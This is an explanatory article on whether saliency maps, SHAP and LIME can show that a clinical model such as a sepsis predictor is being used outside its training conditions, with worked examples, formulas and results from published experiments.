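# Can Saliency Maps, SHAP and LIME Reveal That a Model Is Being Used Outside Its Training Conditions?

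## What do saliency maps, SHAP and LIME show, and what is a deployment mismatch?

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel in an X-ray or a temperature in a patient's record, contributed to it. The best-known techniques are saliency maps, SHAP and LIME. Developers usually draw the scores as a heat map or a bar chart. They show these charts to doctors and other users, hoping that seeing what a prediction is based on will help them judge how much to trust it. Users also need to know whether the model still suits the place where they are using it, and it is much less clear that the charts help with that.

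In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can cause, because it had begun to raise spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, explains that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and, with it, the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped across 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, after the pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had left fewer patients on the wards.

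Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) identify it as a penalised logistic regression in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Such a model essentially multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, and this calculation stays the same when a new virus arrives.

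Clinicians can hover over the sepsis model to see which parameters it takes into account, according to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021). Other hospital models also show how much each variable contributes. Razavian, Major and colleagues (2020) built one for New York University's hospitals, described in *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*. Hovering over a patient's score opens a box that lists the variables with their values and contributions, and a negative contribution counts as protective. *COVID-19 mortality risk assessment* presents an online calculator with a SHAP plot in which red bars mark factors that raise the patient's risk above the population baseline, blue bars mark factors that lower it, and the width of a bar is proportional to the contribution. In the published example, the patient's age and oxygen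 saturation raise the risk, while his temperature and glucose lower it.

If a Michigan clinician had opened such a chart in April 2020 for a feverish patient with COVID-19, it would presumably have shown a bar for temperature pointing toward higher sepsis risk. The meaning of that bar depends on how the software computes it.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

In this section, f is the model and x is its input, with features x₁, x₂ and so on. The output f(x) is a single number, such as the probability of sepsis or an image's score for the class "bird".

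A saliency map in its simplest form is a gradient. For each pixel i the software computes

|∂f/∂xᵢ|

which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with a high rate show up brightly on the map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, list several variants. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

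A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so a saliency map can miss an important feature where the output has levelled off. For example, the output of the one-feature model f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero and the map gives the feature no importance, although setting the feature to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

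Integrated gradients gets round the problem by comparing the input with a baseline b, which for images is often a plain black picture. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradients it meets on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(b). The scores depend on which baseline is chosen, however. With a baseline of 1, the same feature at the same value would score 0. Expected gradients, another variant that Adebayo and colleagues tested, reduces the dependence on any one baseline by averaging over baselines from the training set.

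### SHAP

SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction and divides the difference among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases this division on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

To find a feature's share, imagine that the features of the input are all unknown at the start and become known one at a time. Each time, the expected prediction moves. The size of the move depends on what was known already, so the method averages a feature's moves over every possible order. Let F be the set of all features, S a subset that does not contain feature i, and v(S) the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The SHAP value of feature i is then the sum, over all such subsets S, of

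[ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The bracket on the right is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The fraction on the left is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a sepsis model with two features, fever and blood lactate, predicts an average risk of 4% but a risk of 30% for a patient with a fever and high lactate. Knowing only about the fever would raise the expected prediction to 10%, and knowing only about the lactate would raise it to 16%. Fever therefore adds 6 percentage points if it is considered first and 14 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, 10 points. Lactate adds 12 points if it is first and 20 if it is second, so its SHAP value is 16 points. Adding both values to the 4% average gives the patient's predicted risk of 30%.

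They always do. Writing φᵢ for the SHAP value of feature i and E[f(X)] for the average prediction,

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Lundberg and Lee call this rule local accuracy. They proved that only one additive attribution satisfies both this rule and two other conditions. A feature missing from the input must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features. The theorem is a large part of SHAP's appeal, because only one set of scores is possible once a user accepts the conditions and decides what it means for a feature to be unknown.

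SHAP needs background data because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. The software fills each gap with values from the background data, usually a sample of the training data, runs the model on the completed copies and averages the outputs. Strictly, the definition requires values that fit the known features, so a patient with a fever of 40 °C should get the pulse of a feverish patient. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and draws values from the whole background set.

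The background data also fix the average prediction from which everything else departs. In a linear model with independent features the effect is easy to see, because the SHAP value reduces to

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and E[Xᵢ] its mean in the background data. Suppose that temperature has a weight of 8 points of risk per degree and the patient's temperature is 39 °C. Against a background of general patients with a mean of 37 °C, the fever contributes 16 points. Against patients from an infectious-disease ward with a mean of 38.5 °C, it contributes 4. The prediction for the patient is the same both times, because the average prediction has gone up by the missing 12 points. So a SHAP chart is always a comparison with some particular population, whether or not the chart names it.

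Computing SHAP values exactly requires the expected prediction for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. TreeSHAP, a variant for models made of decision trees, computes exact values quickly. For other models, the software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP came out. LIME needs to be able to run the model but doesn't need access to its internals. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then makes altered copies of the input by randomly deleting words or greying out patches, and records the model's output for each copy. Finally, it fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.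 The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues put this as a minimisation. Let G be the class of simple models on offer. The explanation of input x is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in their experiments simply ruled out any linear model with more than a set number of words or patches. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

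L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain in each copy. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

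A LIME score is a coefficient in an approximation, and the approximation can be poor. If the model is highly non-linear even close to x, no linear model will fit it well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. They also pointed out that patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling every sepia photograph "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. A new scanner that changes the contrast of the whole image would cause a similar problem.

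LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if you drop the complexity penalty and change the weights so that copies of the input with nearly all or nearly none of their parts count the most. With LIME's own weights, the regression does not return Shapley values, and its scores need not add up to the prediction.

### When the setting no longer fits

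Developers can use statistical theory to predict how well a model will perform on new data, as long as those data come from the same distribution as the training and test data. In training, let P(X) be the distribution of inputs and P(Y|X) the probability of each true outcome given the input. P′(X) and P′(Y|X) are the same quantities in deployment.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define new data as out-of-distribution when

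P′(X) ≠ P(X)

and as in-distribution otherwise. This is a definition for a whole batch of inputs. People also use the term of a single input, more loosely, to mean that P(x) is close to zero and the training data contain practically nothing like it. The two uses can come apart. If a hospital starts to admit twice as many ninety-year-olds, its patients as a group have become out-of-distribution, though a model trained on plenty of old people has met every one of them before in all but name.

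Covariate shift is the case in which the inputs change and their meaning does not:

P′(X) ≠ P(X), while P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X)

Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that takes over rural primary care practices, which may change its mix of patients. The model can fail on the new patients because it learned the relation between inputs and outcomes well only where it had many examples.

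Concept drift is a change in the relation itself:

P′(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X)

Mougan and colleagues contrast the appearance of dogs, which stays the same across sets of photographs, with people's buying habits, which differed before, during and after the pandemic. Concept drift can happen even when every input looks ordinary. For example, cardiovascular risk models became inaccurate when statins came into use, because patients with the same measurements now had fewer heart attacks.

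Real cases usually involve more than one kind of shift. The letter about Michigan's sepsis model mentions both covariate shift, in patients' demographic characteristics, and concept drift, in what fever implied. New York University's COVID-19 model is harder to classify. Razavian and colleagues developed it on patients admitted between 3 March and 26 April 2020 and put it into live use at the same institution on 15 May. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the predicted outcome above a random patient without it, was 95.1% on held-out patients from the earlier weeks and 86.8% in live use. Part of the fall may come from the mix of patients. About 46% of the earlier patients had needed heavy oxygen support, against 35% of the later ones, and even in the earlier data the AUROC was only 78.1% at moments when patients were not on such support. Concept drift could also have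 lowered the AUROC, and the AUROC alone cannot separate the two causes.

### Mismatches that the inputs do not record

A deployment mismatch can also occur without any change in the distribution of a model's inputs, for example when the model is used for a new purpose. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2024), authorised a sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, for patients in hospital or the emergency department whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The tool computes a risk score from up to 22 items in the patient's record. It is not meant for monitoring how a patient responds to treatment, and its labelling must include this limitation. A doctor who used it that way would be entering ordinary values of the right items for the right kind of patient, but for a purpose that the developers never tested. Epic's Deterioration Index, a general warning score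 for hospital patients, was similarly put to a new use during the pandemic. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023) notes that the index was not meant for predicting respiratory decline in patients with COVID-19.

A mismatch can also arise when a model gets new users. Epic has since replaced its sepsis model with a second version, which was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems. Although each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A nurse who had learned at Emory that a score of 30 is below the threshold would be badly wrong to assume the same at Michigan, where 30 is about twice the threshold.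 The mismatch would lie in the nurse's habits, which are not among the model's inputs.

Then there are fields that people fill in differently. Finlayson and colleagues give several examples:

- American hospitals moved from one system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10, which defines some conditions differently.
- Routine updates to record software can alter the definition of a variable without anyone intending it.
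- Higher payments for treating sepsis led to a measurable rise in recorded diagnoses of sepsis.

Changes like the last one leave a trace in the data, but it looks the same as a real rise in illness. Other changes may leave almost no trace. For example, if staff begin to enter the time of triage where they used to enter the time of arrival, every value is still a plausible time of day. Formally, a change of this kind is usually concept drift, because the recorded X now has a different relation to Y, even though the patients and the disease have not changed.

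### Why developers expected explanations to guide trust

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that explanations help users decide whether to trust one prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model to behave reasonably once it is deployed. They thought accuracy on held-out data was a weak guide to the second decision, because real-world data often differ significantly from the data used for evaluation. They proposed that people check a model's reasons against what they already know about their field. If a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, a doctor can use her own knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also described dataset shift, a difference between training and test data, as a fault that is particularly hard to detect, and argued that explanations help people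 see what needs fixing.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word obviously has no bearing on religion, so a reader can tell that the classifier would fail on messages from elsewhere. (The paper's better-known experiment, with huskies and wolves, works in much the same way.) But a reader can spot the problem this way only when the feature looks irrelevant. Fever is a textbook reason to suspect sepsis, so a doctor at Michigan would have had no cause to object to it on a chart.

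Clinicians still share this expectation. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians a sepsis tool's results for real patients, with and without SHAP values. The participants read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and reported a better understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result in all 240. All 30 preferred the version with SHAP. At least for these clinicians, the results seem at odds with the view in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) that domain experts typically lack the statistical literacy that such scores require. The study's two main outcomes, correct reading and self-reported understanding, don't measure whether a clinician could identify a patient for whom the tool was unsuitable.

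## Can an attribution say that an input lies outside the training data?

A clinician can spot a mismatch on a chart of attributions only if the mismatch changes the chart. Listing everything the software uses to compute the scores helps show which mismatches would change it.

### The argument from inputs

Adebayo and colleagues define an attribution as a function of the input, the model and the model's output. The output adds nothing new, since the model and the input determine it. Most methods also need something to compare the input with. For SHAP this is the background data, for integrated gradients it is the baseline, and for LIME on tables of numbers it is a set of statistics from the training data. If B stands for all of these, then

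attribution = A(f, x, B)

apart from some random noise in methods that rely on sampling.

The brackets omit two important quantities, P′(X) and P′(Y|X), which describe the inputs and the true outcomes in deployment. Suppose two hospitals run the same model with the same background data, and a patient with the same measurements arrives at each. The software will draw the same chart in both hospitals, even if one of them is in the middle of an epidemic that the developers never saw.

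The argument from inputs shows conclusively that a single explanation cannot reveal concept drift. A does not depend on P(Y|X) or any true outcome, so its value cannot change when only P(Y|X) changes. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) notes that without true outcomes it is often impossible to calculate a model's performance by any method. Mougan and colleagues cite several theorems on when a model's decline cannot be predicted from data without true outcomes, and they accept that their own attribution-based method does not overcome these limits.

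For an unfamiliar input the argument is weaker, because x and B are both in the brackets. If B is a sample of the training data, a program could simply measure how far x lies from it. SHAP uses B for something else. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write the value of a set S of known features as

v(S) = the average of f(x_S, z_rest) over the rows z of B

where x_S means the known features of the input and z_rest means the other features, borrowed from a background row. The input x appears in this formula only inside f. Now take a typical input x and a very strange one, x′, and suppose that the model's output never changes when features from x′ replace the same features from x. Then v(S) is the same for both inputs whatever the set S, and so are all the SHAP values. In other words, what is unfamiliar about an input can affect its scores only as far as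 the model's output responds to it.

In the extreme case, where a model doesn't use a feature at all, Mougan and colleagues show that the feature's SHAP value stays at zero however much its distribution shifts. They count this as an advantage, because a test on the raw data would flag a shift that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But the unused feature may still affect the right answer. For example, if a sepsis model doesn't use pregnancy and a hospital starts running it on a maternity ward, pregnancy may change the right answers without changing the model's behaviour.

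### Two patients with the same predicted risk

An invented example makes the argument concrete. A model predicts the risk of sepsis, in percentage points, as

risk = 10 + 0.4 × (age − 50) + 5 × (lactate − 1.5)

The developers trained the model on patients aged 30 to 70, with a mean age of 50 and a mean blood lactate of 1.5 mmol/L. With the training data as background, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the training mean.

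| | Age | Lactate (mmol/L) | Average risk | Contribution of age | Contribution of lactate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60 | 4.9 | 10 | +4 | +17 | 31 |
| Patient B | 90 | 2.5 | 10 | +16 | +5 | 31 |

Patient A is fairly ill but of an ordinary age for this model. Patient B is 20 years older than anyone in the training data. The developers could check the slope of 0.4 points per year against data from real patients only up to the age of 70, and beyond that age the slope is a guess. The true risk for patients like B might be 31%, 15% or 60%. Her chart would be the same in each case, and it looks as orderly as A's.

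Both sums are also correct. SHAP's documentation describes a check, on by default, that the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's output. This check can catch errors in calculating the scores, but it compares them only with the model's own output, so the scores for a patient aged 200 would pass it too.

To find the size of B's age bar suspicious, a reader would need the scores of many other patients for comparison. Age contributed at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points among the training patients, and B's bar is twice that, but the chart doesn't show this limit. A bar of 16 points isn't unusual in itself, since a lactate of 4.7 produces one for a patient well inside the training range.

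The other methods do no better. The gradient is 0.4 for age and 5 for lactate at every point, so a plain saliency map would be the same for every patient, including A and B. Integrated gradients, with the average patient as the baseline, gives the same numbers as SHAP.

Part of the calculation for B also uses inputs on which nobody has tested the model. To find out what her age contributes, SHAP runs the model on copies of her record that keep her age of 90 but take the lactate value from a training patient. The training data contained no 90-year-olds. The resulting score accurately describes how the model behaves for such people, and would do so even if that behaviour made no medical sense.

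### A different kind of model

B at least gets a larger bar than a 70-year-old would, because a linear model's output changes with every additional year of age. Many models for hospital records instead consist of decision trees. A tree sorts patients by a series of thresholds, such as "is the patient older than 68?", and gives everyone in the same group the same prediction.

Suppose the highest age threshold anywhere in the model is 68. Two patients aged 70 and 90 who are otherwise alike then follow the same branches in every tree, as do the corresponding copies SHAP makes of them, so all their SHAP values are identical. For example, if age is the only feature, the average prediction is 10%, and the model predicts 18% for everyone over 68, then age gets a SHAP value of +8 points for both patients. It gets the same value for a patient whose age was mistyped as 900. In the linear model, that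 typo would give age a contribution of 340 points, which would be hard to miss.

SHAP's software for tree models can work without separate background data. According to SHAP's documentation, it then uses the number of training examples that went down each path of a tree, which the model stores. The software uses these numbers only as weights for its averages. They also wouldn't reliably identify an unfamiliar patient, because the 90-year-old shares her group with all the training patients aged 69 and 70, so the number for that group can be large.

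### A new treatment

In the linear model example, if a new treatment halved the true risk of sepsis, Patient A's risk would fall to 15.5%. The model would still predict 31%, and the chart would still attribute 4 points to age and 17 to lactate, because the treatment would not change the model, the patient's measurements or the background data. A saliency map and a LIME explanation would stay the same for the same reason. Retraining the model on newer patients would change the chart, but the developers would have to suspect the drift first.

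SHAP's software for tree models has one setting that uses true outcomes. It explains the log loss, a measure of how far the prediction was from what actually happened, instead of the prediction itself, so the user has to supply the outcome as well as the input. Patient A's log loss is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37, if she turns out not to have sepsis, and −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, if she does. The setting is an exception to the argument from inputs only because the outcome is an additional input. It doesn't help the clinician at the bedside, who wants the explanation before the outcome is known. One outcome is also weak evidence, since a patient with a 31% risk and a patient with a 15.5% risk could each turn out to have sepsis or not.

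### Lactate in the wrong units

Laboratories report lactate in mmol/L or mg/dL, and a value in mg/dL is about nine times as large. Suppose the hospital's laboratory switches to mg/dL and nobody adjusts the model. A 50-year-old's normal lactate of 1.5 mmol/L is now recorded as 13.5. The model treats this value as mmol/L, so lactate contributes 5 × (13.5 − 1.5) = +60 percentage points, and the predicted risk rises from 10% to 70%.

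A knowledgeable reader may well catch this, because a true lactate of 13.5 mmol/L would mean that the patient was close to death, and a patient who is sitting up and eating breakfast obviously is not. A prediction of 70% for such a patient would be suspicious even without the chart, but the chart helps the reader trace it to lactate.

The opposite mistake is much harder to see. Suppose the developers train an equivalent model in mg/dL, with a mean of 13.5 and a weight of about 0.56 points per mg/dL, and the laboratory then switches to mmol/L. Patient A's dangerous lactate now arrives as 4.9, well below the mean, so it contributes about −5 instead of +17. The chart shows a short bar pointing towards lower risk, as it would for many healthy people, and the predicted risk is only 9%. In the tree model, even the original mistake could pass unnoticed, because if the last threshold for lactate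 is at 4, a value of 13.5 gets the same score as 4.1.

So a reader can spot a unit error from the chart if the error happens to push the model's output far in a direction that seems absurd. This depends on luck, but the chart still has some use as a check.

### Changing the background data

As with the feverish patient in the previous section, the bars depend on the choice of background data, and a sensible choice can make an unfamiliar patient look more ordinary. Suppose that the model moves to a hospital for the elderly, where the mean age is 80 and the mean lactate is still 1.5. Its staff replace the training data with their own patients as the background. The average prediction rises from 10 to 22 points, and the contribution of B's age falls from 16 points to

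0.4 × (90 − 80) = 4

The sum is still right, because 22 + 4 + 5 = 31. For a 70-year-old, the contribution of age changes from +8 to −4, so the chart shows age as protective at the new hospital, when it would have shown it as a risk factor at the old one.

Hwang and colleagues stress that different background distributions define different target values, so 16 and 4 are correct answers to different questions. The score compares B with the patients the model learned from if the background is the training data, and with the other patients on the ward if it is the hospital's own data. A doctor there could reasonably prefer the second comparison, but it removes most of what was odd about her bar. The population shift now appears in the average prediction, where only someone who remembers the old figure of 10 would notice it.

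*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an even simpler example, a model that adds four numbers. For the input 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model outputs 10. With a background of zeros, the scores are the four numbers themselves. With a background of 100 random points between 0 and 10, the average prediction is 20.36 and the scores are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, so every feature appears to lower the output. The paper recommends neither background for general use, because the random one gives scores that poorly reflect how the model works, and zeros are a good choice only for someone who already knows the model's formula.

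*RelShap* (2026), a paper on Shapley values for related data, partly defends the usual practice. It argues that whether the training data or the full data set serves as the background hardly matters as long as the two have nearly the same distribution, and that problems arise when the background differs substantially from the training distribution. This is reassuring for a developer who explains a model on held-out data from the same source, but less so in deployment, where the user is trying to find out whether the two distributions still agree. The paper does not consider large shifts.

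Some methods choose unusual background data on purpose. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) describes a method for explaining why a detector has flagged a reading as abnormal. It selects background rows that closely resemble the reading, so that the comparison respects its context. This makes sense when a detector has already flagged the reading. If somebody did the same for patient B, with a background of people aged 88 on average, her age, which is the most unusual thing about her, would contribute 0.8 points and nearly disappear from the chart.

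To use the chart, a reader therefore has to know what the background is. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise argues, in the context of loan decisions, that a useful interpretation of Shapley values requires access to the background distribution.

The sampling of background rows also adds noise. SHAP's documentation suggests using between 100 and 1,000 random rows. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 rows and explained the same predictions with each draw. In one of their examples, a neural network refused a loan with high confidence. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons. Another run, for the same model and applicant, gave savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. A strange set of reasons may therefore come from the sampling, so it doesn't by itself show that the input is strange.

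In the two-patient model the noise is small. If the training ages are spread evenly from 30 to 70, a sample of 100 rows typically moves the contribution of age by about half a point. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) tested one data set and one neural network, found that larger samples reduce the noise, and recommends using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set. With the whole training set, B's age would contribute exactly 16 points every time, even though she is 20 years outside the data.

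### LIME's fit score

LIME comes with a number that looks more promising. Along with the explanation, the software returns a score for how well its simple linear model fits, and a low score might seem to be a natural warning that something is wrong with the input. LIME's documentation defines this score as the R² of the explanation. With the notation of the previous section, and with f̄ for the weighted average of the model's outputs on the altered copies,

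R² = 1 − [ Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − f̄)² ]

The formula compares the simple model g with the complex model f and does not include the true outcome Y. LIME's code for tables runs f on the altered copies and fits g to those predictions. A score of 1 means that g matches f's predictions perfectly near this input, but f may be completely wrong there.

Suppose a developer sets LIME to use the numbers as they are and to draw its copies around the patient. The sepsis model is linear, so LIME's linear approximation is practically exact, and R² is close to 1 for patients A and B, both before and after the new treatment halves their risk. But a model that correctly follows a sharply curved relation between age and risk would get a low R² on ordinary patients. LIME will fit a model better outside its training data than inside if the model is closer to linear outside.

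### LIME's default settings

The developer in that example changed two settings. By default, LIME handles tables of numbers differently, and the difference matters for extreme values. LIME's source code and its documentation show the following procedure:

1. The software cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data.
2. It makes 5,000 rows, of which the first is the patient herself. For every other row it picks a bin for each feature at random, in proportion to the training data, and draws a value from inside that bin. The lowest bin starts at the training minimum and the highest bin ends at the training maximum.
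3. It replaces each value by a 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the patient's and by a 0 if it doesn't.
4. It fits the linear model to these ones and zeros, giving more weight to the rows that share more bins with the patient.

If the training ages are again spread evenly, LIME cuts age at 40, 50 and 60. Patient B, who is 90, falls in the top bin, and LIME labels her age "age > 60.00". The altered copies in this bin have ages between 60 and 70. Her real age is used in only one of the 5,000 rows.

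*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that with enough copies the default method's scores settle on values that one can work out exactly from the settings and from averages of the model's outputs. For this model, the score for age is the average effect of being in the patient's bin compared with being in the others. Copies in the top bin have an average age of 65, and copies in the other three bins have an average age of 45, so the score is

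0.4 × (65 − 45) = 8 points

With its default settings, LIME gives the same 8 points to a patient of 61, a patient of 70 and B, although the model responds to every year of age. The single row with B's real age changes the result by about a hundredth of a point. SHAP did give B a longer bar than a 70-year-old.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a guide to assessing such methods, notes that binning before sampling makes the copies more like a global sample than a local one, and that the weights have to compensate for this. In B's case, for example, most of the "copies" of a 90-year-old woman are under 60.

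The fit score can even be higher for the less familiar patient. In a version of the model with age as its only feature, R² under the default settings is about 0.7 for B and about 0.1 for A. Risk rises steadily with age, and a yes-or-no feature for the top quarter captures that rise fairly well, while one for the third quarter, where A belongs, captures very little of it. The difference in fit therefore has nothing to do with how familiar the patients are, and a user who took the score as a measure of reliability would trust the prediction for B and distrust the one for A.

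A developer might also try the prediction that LIME's simple model makes for the patient, which LIME prints if the developer turns on an option that is off by default. A large gap between this prediction and the real model's suggests that the copies don't represent the patient well. Suppose the copies in the top bin for lactate average 2.5 mmol/L. For the man whose lactate arrived in mg/dL, the simple model then predicts 13% and the real model 70%. That gap would be an excellent warning, especially since LIME's score for his lactate is the same as for anyone else in the top bin. For B, however, the two predictions are 21% and 31%, and for A they are 17% and 31%. A's gap is larger because her lactate of 4.9 is far above the average of its bin, even though it lies inside the training range. So the gap may catch gross errors, but it doesn't separate patients inside the data from patients outside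 it.

Turning off the bins creates its own problem when the model consists of trees. If LIME draws its copies around B, nearly all of them will be older than 68, the last threshold for age. The model's output hardly varies with age among these copies, so age gets a score near zero. A reader would conclude that age barely matters for this 90-year-old. That is true of the model near her, but only because it had no older patients to learn from.

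The default version of LIME already records the largest training value of each feature, which is 70 for age, and uses it as the upper limit when it draws copies. Comparing the patient's value with this limit would show that B is outside the training range, and would take about one line of code.

### The objection that the value is on the chart

Most charts print the patient's actual values next to the scores. In LIME's tutorial for tables, for example, the display has a column with the original value of each feature. A clinician who looks at B's chart will see the number 90, so it may be unfair to say that the chart hides her age.

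The number helps only a reader who already knows that the training data stop at 70, because the display doesn't show this. LIME's label "age > 60.00" may even suggest the opposite, since it applies to 90 as well as 65. A developer would probably know the age range, and a clinician who had read the validation study carefully might too. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to know it, and nobody could be expected to remember the ranges of 20 laboratory values.

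A reader who knows the range doesn't need the attribution, because she could compare 90 with 70 in the patient's record. The chart does direct her attention to the few features that matter most for the prediction, which saves time when the strange value is among them. But the attribution selects those features by their effect on the model's output. The tutorial's basic display leaves out features that the explanation doesn't use, along with their values, so the reader is least likely to see an extreme value when the model hardly responds to it.

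Printing the training range beside each value also fails when each value is ordinary and only the combination is new. Suppose that lactates in the training data went up to 6, but every patient with a lactate above 5 was over 60. A 32-year-old with a lactate of 6 is inside both ranges, although the training data included no patient that young with a lactate that high. His attributions are −7.2 points for age and +22.5 for lactate, and his total predicted risk is 25.3%, which is lower than A's. The problem is worse with images, because every pixel in an image from an unfamiliar scanner can have a brightness that is common in the training data.

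## How do attributions behave when tested on unfamiliar inputs?

The argument from inputs allows an unfamiliar image to change a heat map, as long as the model's output responds to whatever is unfamiliar about it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could see such changes. They planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and applied 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates its values from a sample of subsets. The faults were:

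- a misleading background, with every bird in the training data against sky and every dog against bamboo
- wrong labels on 10% of the training images
- damaged weights, with some layers of a trained network reset to random values
- unfamiliar inputs, of a kind that the network had never met in training

### Clothing explained by a digit classifier

Adebayo and colleagues used Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, as the unfamiliar inputs. They computed attributions for each picture with a network trained on clothing, and with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A digit classifier can only label a shirt as a digit, so if attributions reveal unfamiliar inputs at all, they should do so in this case.

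They compared each map with the one from the clothing network in two ways. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages over 190 pictures for six of the methods:

| Method | Digits: similarity | Digits: rank correlation | Birds and dogs: similarity | Birds and dogs: rank correlation | ImageNet: similarity | ImageNet: rank correlation |
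|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.05 |

(VarGrad maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network.)

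Two maps can look alike even when their pixel rankings are almost unrelated, partly because of the picture itself. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so the black area around a shirt scores zero whatever the network has learned. The shirt's outline therefore shows up in the digit classifier's map too. Inside the outline, the two networks' maps can differ completely in which pixels count for the prediction and which count against it.

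Rank correlation also gives pixels that nobody looks at as much weight as the bright ones. Suppose two maps of 100 pixels share the same 5 bright pixels, and the other 95 are nearly black and ranked in a different random order in each map. The maps would look the same, but their rank correlation would be only about 0.14.

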